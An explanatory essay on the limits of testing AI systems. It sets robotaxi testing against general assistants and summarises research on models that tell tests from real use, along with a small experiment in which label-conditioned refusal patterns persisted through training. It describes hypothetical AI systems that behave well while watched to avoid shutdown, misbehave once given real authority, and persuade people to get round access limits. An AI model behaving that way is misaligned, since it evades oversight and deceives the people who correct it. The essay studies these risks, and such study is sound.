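A robotaxi company can test its cars with real cones on a closed course, but a developer can't fully find out what an AI system would do with real control over a bank or a power grid without giving it that control. A simulation can copy the screens and messages, but the stakes aren't real, and a capable model may detect the difference.

Barzdukas and colleagues say there is already extensive evidence that leading models can distinguish artificial tests from real use. Shah and colleagues explain why this matters by comparing two systems that act identically throughout training. One does what its developers intend. The other pursues something else but behaves well while they are watching so that they won't shut it down. If the second system misbehaves only when it has real authority, ten million clean tests without that authority put no limit on how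 often it will misbehave once it has it.

Barzdukas and colleagues built a harmless small-scale version. They taught a small language model two patterns of behaviour. In one, it answered questions labelled "Distribution: A" and refused those labelled "Distribution: B". In the other, it did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers on A alone. Accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on A and fell from 40 percent to zero on B, although the questions differed only in their labels. The model still had the ability to answer the B questions, but training had selected the pattern in which it refused them.

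In a version with six labels, training on any three led the model to refuse the other three. In another, the labels were years. Training on questions from 2025 didn't help with those from 2026, and further training on 2026 didn't help with 2027. A developer who retrained such a model after each failure would always be a year behind. The researchers put these patterns into the model deliberately, so the experiments don't show how likely such patterns are to arise on their own.

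Some conditions also stay fixed throughout training because the world hasn't changed yet. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a person's social life. It learns to book restaurants and keeps booking them once the pandemic begins, even though the person would prefer a video call.

General-purpose assistants are in a weaker position than robotaxis because they have no declared operating limits comparable to a map, a list of road types and a limit on snow. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the models behind them as operating in "high-dimensional, open-ended spaces". Users can send an assistant almost any text, and a company's usage policy restricts what people may do with the assistant but does not determine which inputs it will receive. Testers therefore have no list of conditions to cover, and the developer can't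 respond to a failure by excluding one condition, as a robotaxi company can by removing a road type from its list.

A business that uses such a model can still limit what the model can do. An assistant without access to payments can't transfer money itself, whatever goal it has learned. The limit protects less if the assistant can persuade someone with access to make the payment, and businesses have a commercial reason to loosen the limit as the assistant becomes more useful.
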